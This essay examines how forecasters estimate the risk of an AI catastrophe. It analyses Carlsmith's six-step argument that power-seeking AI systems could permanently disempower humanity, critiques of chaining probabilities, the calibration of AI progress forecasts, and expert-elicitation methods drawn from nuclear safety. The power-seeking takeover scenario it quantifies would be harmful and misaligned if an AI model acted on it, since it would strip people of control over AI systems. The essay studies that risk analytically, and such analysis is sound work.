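3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use.
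4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy published twelve readers' reviews of the argument, most of which included the reader's own probabilities. Later, 21 superforecasters answered nearly the same questions. The table compares Carlsmith's probabilities with those of the least worried reviewer and a very worried one, and with the superforecasters' medians in May 2023.

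| Step | Carlsmith | Least worried reviewer | Very worried reviewer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
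| Product of the six | 5% | 0.00002% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the steps. He had never claimed much precision. When he entered low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Drawing each value from a distribution gave a narrower range, but he warned that this method missed some of the correlations.

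The range of plausible estimates is much wider when the errors in the steps are correlated. Suppose the odds for each of his six steps could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, the range around 5% runs from roughly 2% to 9%. If all six move together, it runs from 0.9% to 18%. The simple formula for small factors would have put the top of that second range at 64 times 5%, or more than 300%.

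The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to above 77%, a factor of nearly four million. Their median was about 3% and their mean about 17%. Open Philanthropy was seeking comments on an argument rather than surveying a field, so these averages are weak evidence about expert opinion in general. But although the reviewers had all read the same long report, they disagreed about as widely as the participants in the 2022 tournament.

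They agreed much more about some steps than others. Nearly everyone who answered the question about incentives gave at least 50%, but answers on whether humanity would lose power ranged from below 1% to 95%. The superforecasters gave the first three steps higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their overall risk estimate was still lower because they thought people would contain the damage, and because many of them doubted that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe in his sense. That doubt is partly about ethics, which a good forecasting record doesn't especially qualify someone to judge.

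The flawed-argument formula changes the least worried reviewer's estimate far more than it changes Carlsmith's. If Carlsmith's reasoning has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case is between 1% and 20%, his estimate moves from 5% to somewhere between 4% and 8%. The least worried reviewer's estimate is 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. If that reviewer's reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 5%, the estimate rises to about 1 in 20,000, which is 250 times the original. The original estimate is so low mainly because two of the reviewer's six answers were 0.1% and 0.5%, and an estimate that close to zero requires great confidence in both.

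### Does splitting a story into steps push its probability down?

Some critics think a long chain of steps will produce a low probability almost regardless of the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this the "multiple stage fallacy". People may be reluctant to give any step more than, say, 90%. Six steps at 90% multiply to 53%, ten to 35% and twenty to 12%, so a writer could make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

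People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. In a world where AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, governments and companies have presumably failed to control them several times. Someone who estimates the fifth step while picturing today's world may give it too low a probability.

The same reluctance raises the estimate if the forecaster starts from survival. One reviewer thought that many things must go right for humanity to keep control, rather than that many must go wrong for humanity to lose it. If catastrophe requires six events with an 80% chance each, its probability is 26%, but if survival requires six such events, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. A cautious forecaster who never goes above 80% could arrive at either number, depending on whether the question breaks down catastrophe or survival.

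Carlsmith acknowledges these biases but replies that a person who estimates the risk in few steps, or directly, may overlook how many things have to happen first. Some events require a long series of conditions, and listing them shows readers which ones they disagree about. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% and Carlsmith's of 5%, for example, would not have revealed that the superforecasters were more worried than he was about the early steps.

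He also tried a version with three steps, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and another that asked about the chance of avoiding each problem. Both again gave about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, because he already knew his six-step answer.

It is more informative to compare the product of the steps with people's direct estimates of the overall risk. The very worried reviewer's steps multiply to 44%, but their direct estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median direct estimate was 1%. The gap is proportionally smaller in a survey of 42 people, described below, where the steps multiply to 19% and the direct estimate was 23%.

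In each case the product is lower than the direct answer, as the critics would expect. This doesn't show that the direct answers are better. Part of the superforecasters' gap may be statistical, because the product of a group's medians usually differs from the median of its members' products. A direct answer can also include routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out.

Carlsmith describes his figure as a lower bound because it omits other routes to catastrophe. For example, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that obeys them or AI does harm without seeking power.

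Analysts who worry that their chain of steps is too narrow can keep it and easily add other routes to the catastrophe, provided they can estimate the probability of each. For example, two independent routes with probabilities of 5% and 3% give a combined risk of 1 − (0.95 × 0.97), or about 7.9%. The combined estimate still omits any route that nobody has thought of.

### Giving every step a distribution

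*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, argues that the single numbers in such chains are misleading. Froolow entered it in a contest that the Future Fund, a grant-maker, ran to test its own views on AI. The essay considers the risk that out-of-control AI permanently takes power from humanity and causes an existential catastrophe, assuming that someone has invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as a person.

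Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey used Carlsmith's steps but dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step for the chance that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

To put a range on this figure, Froolow built 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each combined six answers, one for each step, drawn separately at random, so a single forecast could mix answers from different people. About 38% of the forecasts fell into the lowest risk category, and just over half were below 3%. Around 5% were at 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which Froolow presents as the essay's best estimate of the risk.

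Multiplication makes the distribution of results lopsided. One answer of 5% cuts the product by a factor of 20, and no answer at another step can make up for it, because no probability exceeds 100%. Froolow is therefore right that most of the results will lie below their average.

If the 5,000 forecasts are considered equally likely to be right, the overall probability of catastrophe is their ordinary mean, which is just under 10%, not 1.6%. The high forecasts raise it. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, which is already more than 1.6%.

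Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. They used it to answer a different kind of question. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would have ten billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of finding none, so the mean is a poor guide to what we should expect to see. The mean of several possible risks, by contrast, is itself a probability, as in the earlier example of the two urns.

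The essay's case for the distribution is stronger than its case for the 1.6%. A government might respond to a 1% risk much as it does to natural pandemics, and to a 50% risk by giving up much of the economic benefit of AI. A plan designed for the average might suit neither. Froolow therefore recommends research into which situation we are in, and finds that the most useful question is whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to overcome humanity. The self-described experts put the probability of this at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents, and the difference explains most of the gap between their overall estimates.

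The random mixing of answers also assumes that the steps are independent, which has a large effect on the mean. Suppose a pessimist gives each of six steps 90% and an optimist gives each 20%. The pessimist's overall estimate is 53% and the optimist's is 0.006%, so their average is 27%. Picking each step's answer at random from either person instead gives an average of only 2.8%. Hardly any of the mixed forecasts use the pessimist's answer for every step, although the pessimist may be right about all six for one underlying reason.

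Froolow's respondents were less consistent than these two people, but the effect is still visible. Multiplying each person's own six answers gives a mean of about 17%. Mixing answers from different people, which assumes the answers are independent, lowers the mean to just under 10% and the geometric mean from about 2.3% to 1.6%. The choice of a geometric mean therefore lowers the headline figure more than the assumption of independence does.

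*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* calls its method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and gives an example in which the correlation comes from facts about the world rather than people's attitudes. If engineers first achieve AGI by simulating a human brain, the result might also be easier to align with human values, so the answer to one step would change the answer to another. Merging the steps that seemed most closely linked, which left four, made extremely low results rarer but barely changed the geometric mean. This is some evidence that the number of steps has little effect on the mean, but it doesn't test what happens if the remaining four are also correlated.

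The distributions have another limitation. Each respondent gave a single probability per step, so the spread shows only how much people disagreed.

### Steps that later evidence can't measure

The probability Carlsmith gives each step is like the factor of 0.2 that the Reactor Safety Study applied to most cancers from low doses received slowly. Both are numbers below one, chosen by judgment, that lower the final estimate. Setting such a number to one shows how much it lowers the estimate. If Carlsmith's third step were certain, for example, his 5% would become about 13%.

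The advisers' radiation factors were judgments that scaled down a rate scientists had estimated from data on the bomb survivors, so removing the factors still left a usable upper estimate. Carlsmith's figure consists entirely of judgments, so removing every step from his chain leaves a risk of 100%, which is not an estimate.

Researchers could later test the radiation factor by following nuclear workers, but the AI steps are harder to test. As some of them come true or fail to, forecasters can revise the rest. If the first two came true, for instance, Carlsmith's remaining four probabilities would multiply to about 10%. But each step is a one-off event, so its outcome can't show whether its probability was right. Tests of existing AI systems can provide evidence on the third step, although that step concerns more capable systems. The fifth step, on which the reviewers disagreed so much, is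 the hardest to check, because nobody would be able to correct the estimate if humanity did permanently lose power to AI.

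## Have AI experts' checkable forecasts been overconfident?

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but they had given most of the outcomes a reasonable chance. The clearest overconfidence is in superforecasters' predictions from 2022. People who follow AI closely have done fairly well at forecasting one year ahead, and some of their errors were overestimates.

A forecast can have a wrong median without having too narrow a range. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side of it, and an 80% range leaves 10%. Suppose a forecaster's median for an AI's test score is 50%, and they give a 15% chance to a score of 80% or more. If the AI scores 80%, the median was 30 points too low, but the score is inside both ranges. If the forecaster had given a score that high only a 3% chance, it would be outside both.

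### Three-year forecasts from 2022

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
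| Best AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are the chances each group gave to progress at least this fast, the olympiad result was outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and the MATH and MMLU results were inside their 90% ranges but outside their 80% ranges. The experts' 90% ranges contained all four results, and their 80% ranges contained all but the olympiad result.

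All four results were above both groups' medians. If the questions were independent, a calibrated group would have about a 1 in 600 chance of doing as badly as the superforecasters, who had every outcome land in the top 20.1% of their forecast distributions. But the questions were far from independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If the four questions amounted to a single event, the chance would be about 1 in 5. The actual chance is somewhere in between, so the results are fairly good evidence that the superforecasters were overconfident about AI and weak evidence that the experts were.

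The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and domain experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual amount and the experts' was 60 times.

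Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

### Forecasts one year ahead

Shorter-term forecasts about AI have a better record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who predicted how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most of the respondents through its newsletter and social media. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

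| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
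| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for research problems and hard mathematics were almost exactly right. Forecasts were too high for software repairs and public concern, and too low for hacking. Some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The worst underestimate was for revenue. This was partly because the survey's starting figure was several months old, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion.

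These medians show the direction of the group's errors but not whether individual ranges were too narrow, since an expert who predicted $16 billion might have given a 90% range of $8 billion to $35 billion.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of the danger from its own models in three areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. If the probabilities were right and the events independent, that would happen about 12% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecasts were poor.

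The 30% figure is still the most interesting of the three. Forecasters doubted that a model could invent a new biological threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they were wrong to doubt that models could meaningfully help people with only basic training. Epoch AI points to a study from the same year in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated this kind of help. The Forecasting Research Institute published its work on the subject, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, in July 2025. Both outcomes are judgments of what models can do. They provide little evidence of how often people will use models for an attack, which also depends on motives, laboratory skills and access to materials.

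Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made a larger error in a shorter time. In late 2025 they forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

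GPT-5.2's result is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader replied that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and each of the leading earlier models had solved one. Earlier models had together solved three. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate anywhere from about 17% to 54%. But even the bottom of that range is above the median forecast for 2026, so the median was too low.

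Older forecasts had a similar mixture of errors. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had been resolved and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of publications. The machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 were reasonably well calibrated about milestones, though progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming.

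### The Riemann hypothesis

The panel's best-known forecast is about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one had been solved by summer 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve another.

| Deadline (end of year) | Median | Middle half of the experts' answers |
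|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems in 2026. In September, 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI showed that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's AI model, Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two groups of specialists confirmed it the next day (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*).

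*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* sets two conditions for a "Yes" answer to its survey question. The Clay Institute must credibly report a solution by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. If people solved the problem with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced that contribution without AI. If the institute makes no such report by the deadline, the answer is "No".

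Alpöge has said that Claude often "outpaced" him and made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The institute's president has called the proof "an announcement of historic significance". But according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute has not decided whether to award the prize, and its president notes that the rules predate AI. The event the forecasters were asked about has happened in substance, but it does not yet clearly meet the formal conditions.

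The delay could reverse the official result. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules*, at least two years must pass between a solution's publication and a prize. The survey requires only a report that a solution exists, not a prize. But if the institute makes that report only when it awards a prize, the forecast for 2027 will count as "No" even though AI solved two problems more than a year before the deadline. Many experts who gave low probabilities cited the two-year rule, so their answers were partly forecasts of the institute's procedure.

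If the question concerns only the mathematics, the median expert, who gave a 10% chance, was surprised but not refuted, since such events happen one time in ten. The speed of the solution was more surprising than the solution itself. If the 10% was spread evenly over the 27 months to the deadline, the chance of a solution by September 2026 was only about 4%. That date would fall just outside a 90% range, although the experts never gave one. A quarter of them had put the chance by 2027 at 3% or less, and their confidence looks harder to defend.

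Some experts outside the panel did worse and some did better. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said that AI was "very far away" from producing anything serious on the problems. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company and a team of mathematicians could solve one of them, later identified as Navier-Stokes, within 12 to 18 months. OpenAI solved it 20 months after his forecast, so he was slightly too optimistic about the date and wrong about who would solve it first.

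### A change of trend

Forecasters who extended past trends were likely to guess too low because growth in AI capabilities sped up. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. By early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. METR's November 2026 report gives the same yearly growth, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and finds that public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours.

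Such a change causes larger errors in longer forecasts. A forecast of 3.3-fold yearly growth, when the true rate was tenfold, would be too low by a factor of 3 after one year and 9 after two. A range with an error factor of 4 would contain the first result but miss the second. This is another case of model uncertainty, since the trend itself changed.

The acceleration may not apply to everything AI does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up in several measures after 2024, but most of them involve programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on the results. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's figures show no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, although the forecast period runs through 2027.

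In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could surpass its ordinary users at forecasting by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. An AI won the site's seasonal tournament in September, and others came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also reports that a July analysis put AI systems level with superforecasters. These are not quite the comparisons in Metaculus's projection, but they suggest that the projection was not overconfident.

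The panel's members have changed their minds only a little about AI's impact by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question from the summer of 2025 that rates this impact on a scale where level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the later survey, the average expert gave a 35% probability to level 8, 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10 and 30% to lower levels. The 0.2 rise in the experts' average is small compared with that spread, so their later views on this question stayed well within the uncertainty they had expressed. The second survey took place in April and May 2026, before the results in mathematics.

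### Do experts give wider ranges when they disagree with others?

An expert whose forecast is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less certain, and the panel's figures suggest that experts don't fully allow for this. On questions where experts could express uncertainty, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes 49% of the total variation in forecasts to the experts' own ranges and 51% to disagreement between them. Experts who disagree that much can't all be calibrated. If the pooled distribution is right and all the curves are roughly bell-shaped, a typical expert's 90% range would contain the truth only about 65% of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether the pooled distribution is right.

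Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) examined this question directly in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to estimate how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers asked each expert for about 50 estimates, such as the number of attackers or the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, for AI models of increasing ability. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

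For each expert, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of each best guess from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges were always widest where the disagreement was greatest, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts seem to have known where their views were unusual and widened their ranges there, while others hardly did so.

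This correlation measures experts' awareness of their own uncertainty, not their calibration. Suppose an expert gives a range 10 points wide when their estimate is close to the group's and 40 points wide when it is far away. Halving every range would leave the correlation the same, but the ranges would contain the truth less often. An expert whose ranges are all equally wide would score near zero, even though those ranges might contain the truth every time. Murray and colleagues warn that all nine experts could be far from the true value.

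The study measures widths and distances in the units of each estimate. A number of attackers can vary far more than a probability can, so combining the two kinds of estimate would produce some correlation between width and distance even if experts never thought about disagreement. An expert can also sometimes reasonably be confident while disagreeing with the group, as Edward Radford was on the 1980 radiation committee. An expert with good evidence that the others lack shouldn't widen a range just because the others disagree.

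Murray and colleagues also had a language model simulate five experts. The simulated experts agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did and gave narrower ranges, but the width of their ranges matched their level of disagreement less consistently. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts' estimates. The simulated experts' agreement is a poor reason for confidence because one model produced all their estimates.

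### From capabilities to catastrophe

Experts who underestimated AI's progress may have underestimated its dangers too, but not necessarily. In the panel's mid-2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who keeps those two figures fixed, ignores the cases in between, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance would put the overall risk at 4%. If the results of 2026 led them to raise the chance of rapid progress to 75%, their estimate of the risk would double to 8%.

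That calculation assumes the risk under rapid progress stays at 10%. A capability forecast addresses only how likely rapid progress is, not how risky it would be. If the same events also led governments and companies to take better precautions, and that risk fell to 5%, the overall figure would be about 4.3%, almost where it started. If precautions fell further behind, the overall figure could rise well above 8%.

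The panel's members disagree about the second. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both optimists and pessimists expect faster progress to raise the risk, because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some also expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a very large one can happen. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because the models had already been released, but it shows that governments can act quickly.

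Experts also expect harm to grow much less than capabilities. They forecast that Americans would report $46 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The second figure is only 52% higher, although AI's abilities differ greatly between the two scenarios. The experts may be underestimating again, but a good record of forecasting AI test scores would not qualify anyone to judge whether they are.

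The forecasts scored so far give little reason to favor either high or low estimates of catastrophic risk. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that these are only the first results. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

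Mathematical ability may also be a poor guide to dangerous ability. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The article also raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Taking power from humanity would require success in many areas where no computer can check the answer, and progress in those areas is harder to measure.

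Some events that would change forecasters' estimates have little to do with AI's abilities. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, in the institute's follow-up to the tournament, a declared war between major powers lasting at least a year was one of the events that would most affect the concerned group's estimate. Such a war might lead governments to race to build more powerful systems.

A sceptic in that project whose 0.1% estimate depended on slow progress still has good reason to raise it, because AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters predicted. For a sceptic who expected rapid progress but trusted people to contain the damage, the relevant evidence is how well companies and governments have handled the failures so far.

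## Which methods give more honest ranges, and what do they cost?

Structured interviews have produced ranges wide enough to include later findings that fell outside the Reactor Safety Study's ranges, and test questions can show which experts' ranges deserve more trust. Both methods are slow and need many people. They work best for quantities that someone could in principle measure, so they are hard to apply to the chance of an AI catastrophe.

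### From NUREG-1150 to the joint panels

In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a new risk study of five American nuclear plants. Its analysts formally questioned experts about equipment failures, the course of an accident and the amount of radioactive material released. But Gregory and Harper, of Sandia National Laboratories, report that the study treated only the weather as uncertain when it calculated the consequences of a release. It therefore left out uncertainty about cancer risk, one of the main weaknesses that the Lewis review had found in the 1975 study.

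The NRC and the European Commission began a joint project in 1991 to fill this gap. They put more than 1,900 questions to about 70 experts on eight panels, whose subjects ranged from the spread of a radioactive plume to cancer. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes*, describe the procedure, which refined the one used for NUREG-1150:

1. The organisers chose the quantities that mattered most to the results and wrote questions about them.
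2. Outside specialists tried the questions to check that they were clear and not too numerous.
3. Selection committees in the United States and Europe chose experts from a long list of nominees, looking for a balance of viewpoints as well as good publications.
4. At a first meeting, the experts practised giving probabilities and discussed the questions.
5. They worked alone for 6 to 10 weeks, using any model they liked, and wrote down their reasons.
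6. Most panels then met again to compare methods, without revealing their numbers.
7. An interviewer trained in probability helped each expert settle on a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity.
8. The analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights and published the individual answers and reasons without names.

The organisers asked the experts to estimate only quantities that an experiment could in principle measure. For example, the standard model of a plume gives its sideways spread at distance x as ax^b. Nobody can observe a or b, so the organisers asked about the spread at several distances and calculated the constants from the answers. Experts who rejected the formula could still answer, and their doubts about it could widen the range.

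### Were the new ranges wider?

For cancer, the new range was much wider than the old one. The 1975 study estimated the risk from a large, fast dose at 122 deaths per million person-rem, and its upper estimate for such doses was no higher. The joint panel's central estimate, in the same units, was 1,020, with a 90% range of about 350 to 2,850. The top of that range is about eight times the bottom, and the whole range is above the 1975 figure.

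The range was also wider than the spread among published estimates. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, list four other estimates, which run from about 500 to 1,200. They warn that such a spread does not measure uncertainty.

The 2006 BEIR committee's estimate of about 825, before its reduction for slow doses, falls well inside the panel's range. This was a fairly easy test because the experts already had the 1990 BEIR report's estimate of 790, and a later estimate would have fallen outside the range only if it were less than half or more than three times that figure. The panel also answered test questions about the bomb survivors, but the organisers could not score the experts at the time because the answers were not due until 2001.

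The procedure did not widen every range. The panel on early deaths gave a 90% range of 2.2 to 4.5 gray for the whole-body dose that, received quickly, kills half of those exposed, and Gregory and Harper found that the panel's results broadly agreed with an earlier study's. For deaths from thyroid cancer, the top of the range was at least 100,000 times the bottom. The experts evidently gave narrow ranges where they had good data and very wide ones where the data were poor or they disagreed.

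### Weighting experts by their test results

The joint project weighted experts equally, partly so that every approach to modelling was represented. Cooke's method instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

An analyst collects 10 to 30 questions whose answers the experts don't know. Predictions in the experts' own field are best, followed by questions about unpublished measurements or neighbouring fields. The analyst then uses the experts' answers to calculate each expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly.

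Calibration is not enough, because an expert could give absurdly wide ranges on nine questions in ten, an absurdly narrow one on the tenth, and still achieve a 90% hit rate. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes a scale that covers all the experts' answers, with a margin of 10% at each end, and calculates

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ).

The three percentiles divide the scale into four intervals. Here pᵢ is the probability the expert gives to interval i (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, in order), and rᵢ is the share of the scale that the interval covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one whose percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

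The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration and information scores to get a weight, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose the first expert has a calibration score of 0.01 and the second has 0.5. Their products are about 0.012 and 0.28, so the first gets 4% of the weight and the second gets 96%. Calibration usually determines the weights, because calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of 3.

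Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. The analyst tries different minimums and keeps the one that gives the best-scoring combination. Cooke and Goossens compare the results with those from equal weighting on seven of the joint panels.

| Panel | Calibration score, equal weights | Calibration score, performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the plume | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Material settling in dry weather | 0.001 | 0.52 |
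| Material washed out by rain | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Transfer to farm animals | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Transfer through soil and plants | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Doses from material inside the body | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Early health effects | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Performance weighting also gave a higher information score on every panel. Even equal weighting could help a great deal. Each of the seven experts on early health effects had a calibration score of 0.0001, but their equally weighted average scored 0.07. Neither method achieved good calibration on the soil panel.

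The table makes performance weighting look better than it is, because the analysts chose the weights and scored the results on the same questions. Luck alone can produce a high score. If eight experts were all perfectly calibrated, their scores would average 0.5, but the best would typically score about 0.89. On two of the panels, a single expert received all the weight. One of these was the dry-weather panel, whose score fell from 0.52 to 0.05 when the analysts removed that expert.

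A fairer test is to set the weights using one group of questions and score the result on another. The Dutch office-rent panel described earlier comes close to this. Its best expert stayed well calibrated on new questions, though these closely resembled the old ones.

For unprecedented events, suitable test questions may not exist. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge having no direct proof that skill on questions from a neighbouring field carries over to the questions of interest. An analyst could test AI specialists on next year's cyberattacks, safety tests or new laws. The analyst would learn something about their judgment of AI and institutions, but little about whether they can estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses control.

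### What the NRC asks for now

The NRC has not decided whether to weight experts by performance. In the 2024 guidance, its staff worry that weighting without a clear rationale could add new biases, and they leave the question for future work.

The guidance concentrates on how the panel argues. "Resource experts" present the data and its limits without making estimates. "Proponent experts" make the estimates and defend them against challenges. "Technical integrators" question both groups and build the final distribution. The process doesn't require participants to agree, and it normally takes three workshops: one to examine the evidence, one to give individual judgments and one to criticise the combined result.

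Members must disclose conflicts of interest and give their own views rather than their employers'. Independent reviewers follow the work from the start, while there is still time to add a missing model or viewpoint. The final report must preserve each expert's answers, explain how outlying views affect the result and, where possible, state how long the result should remain valid.

These rules address the Lewis review's complaint that the 1975 team was too narrow. They don't assume that experts can decide to be less overconfident. The NRC's staff say that making experts aware of biases seems to have little effect, though they still recommend training with exercises and feedback.

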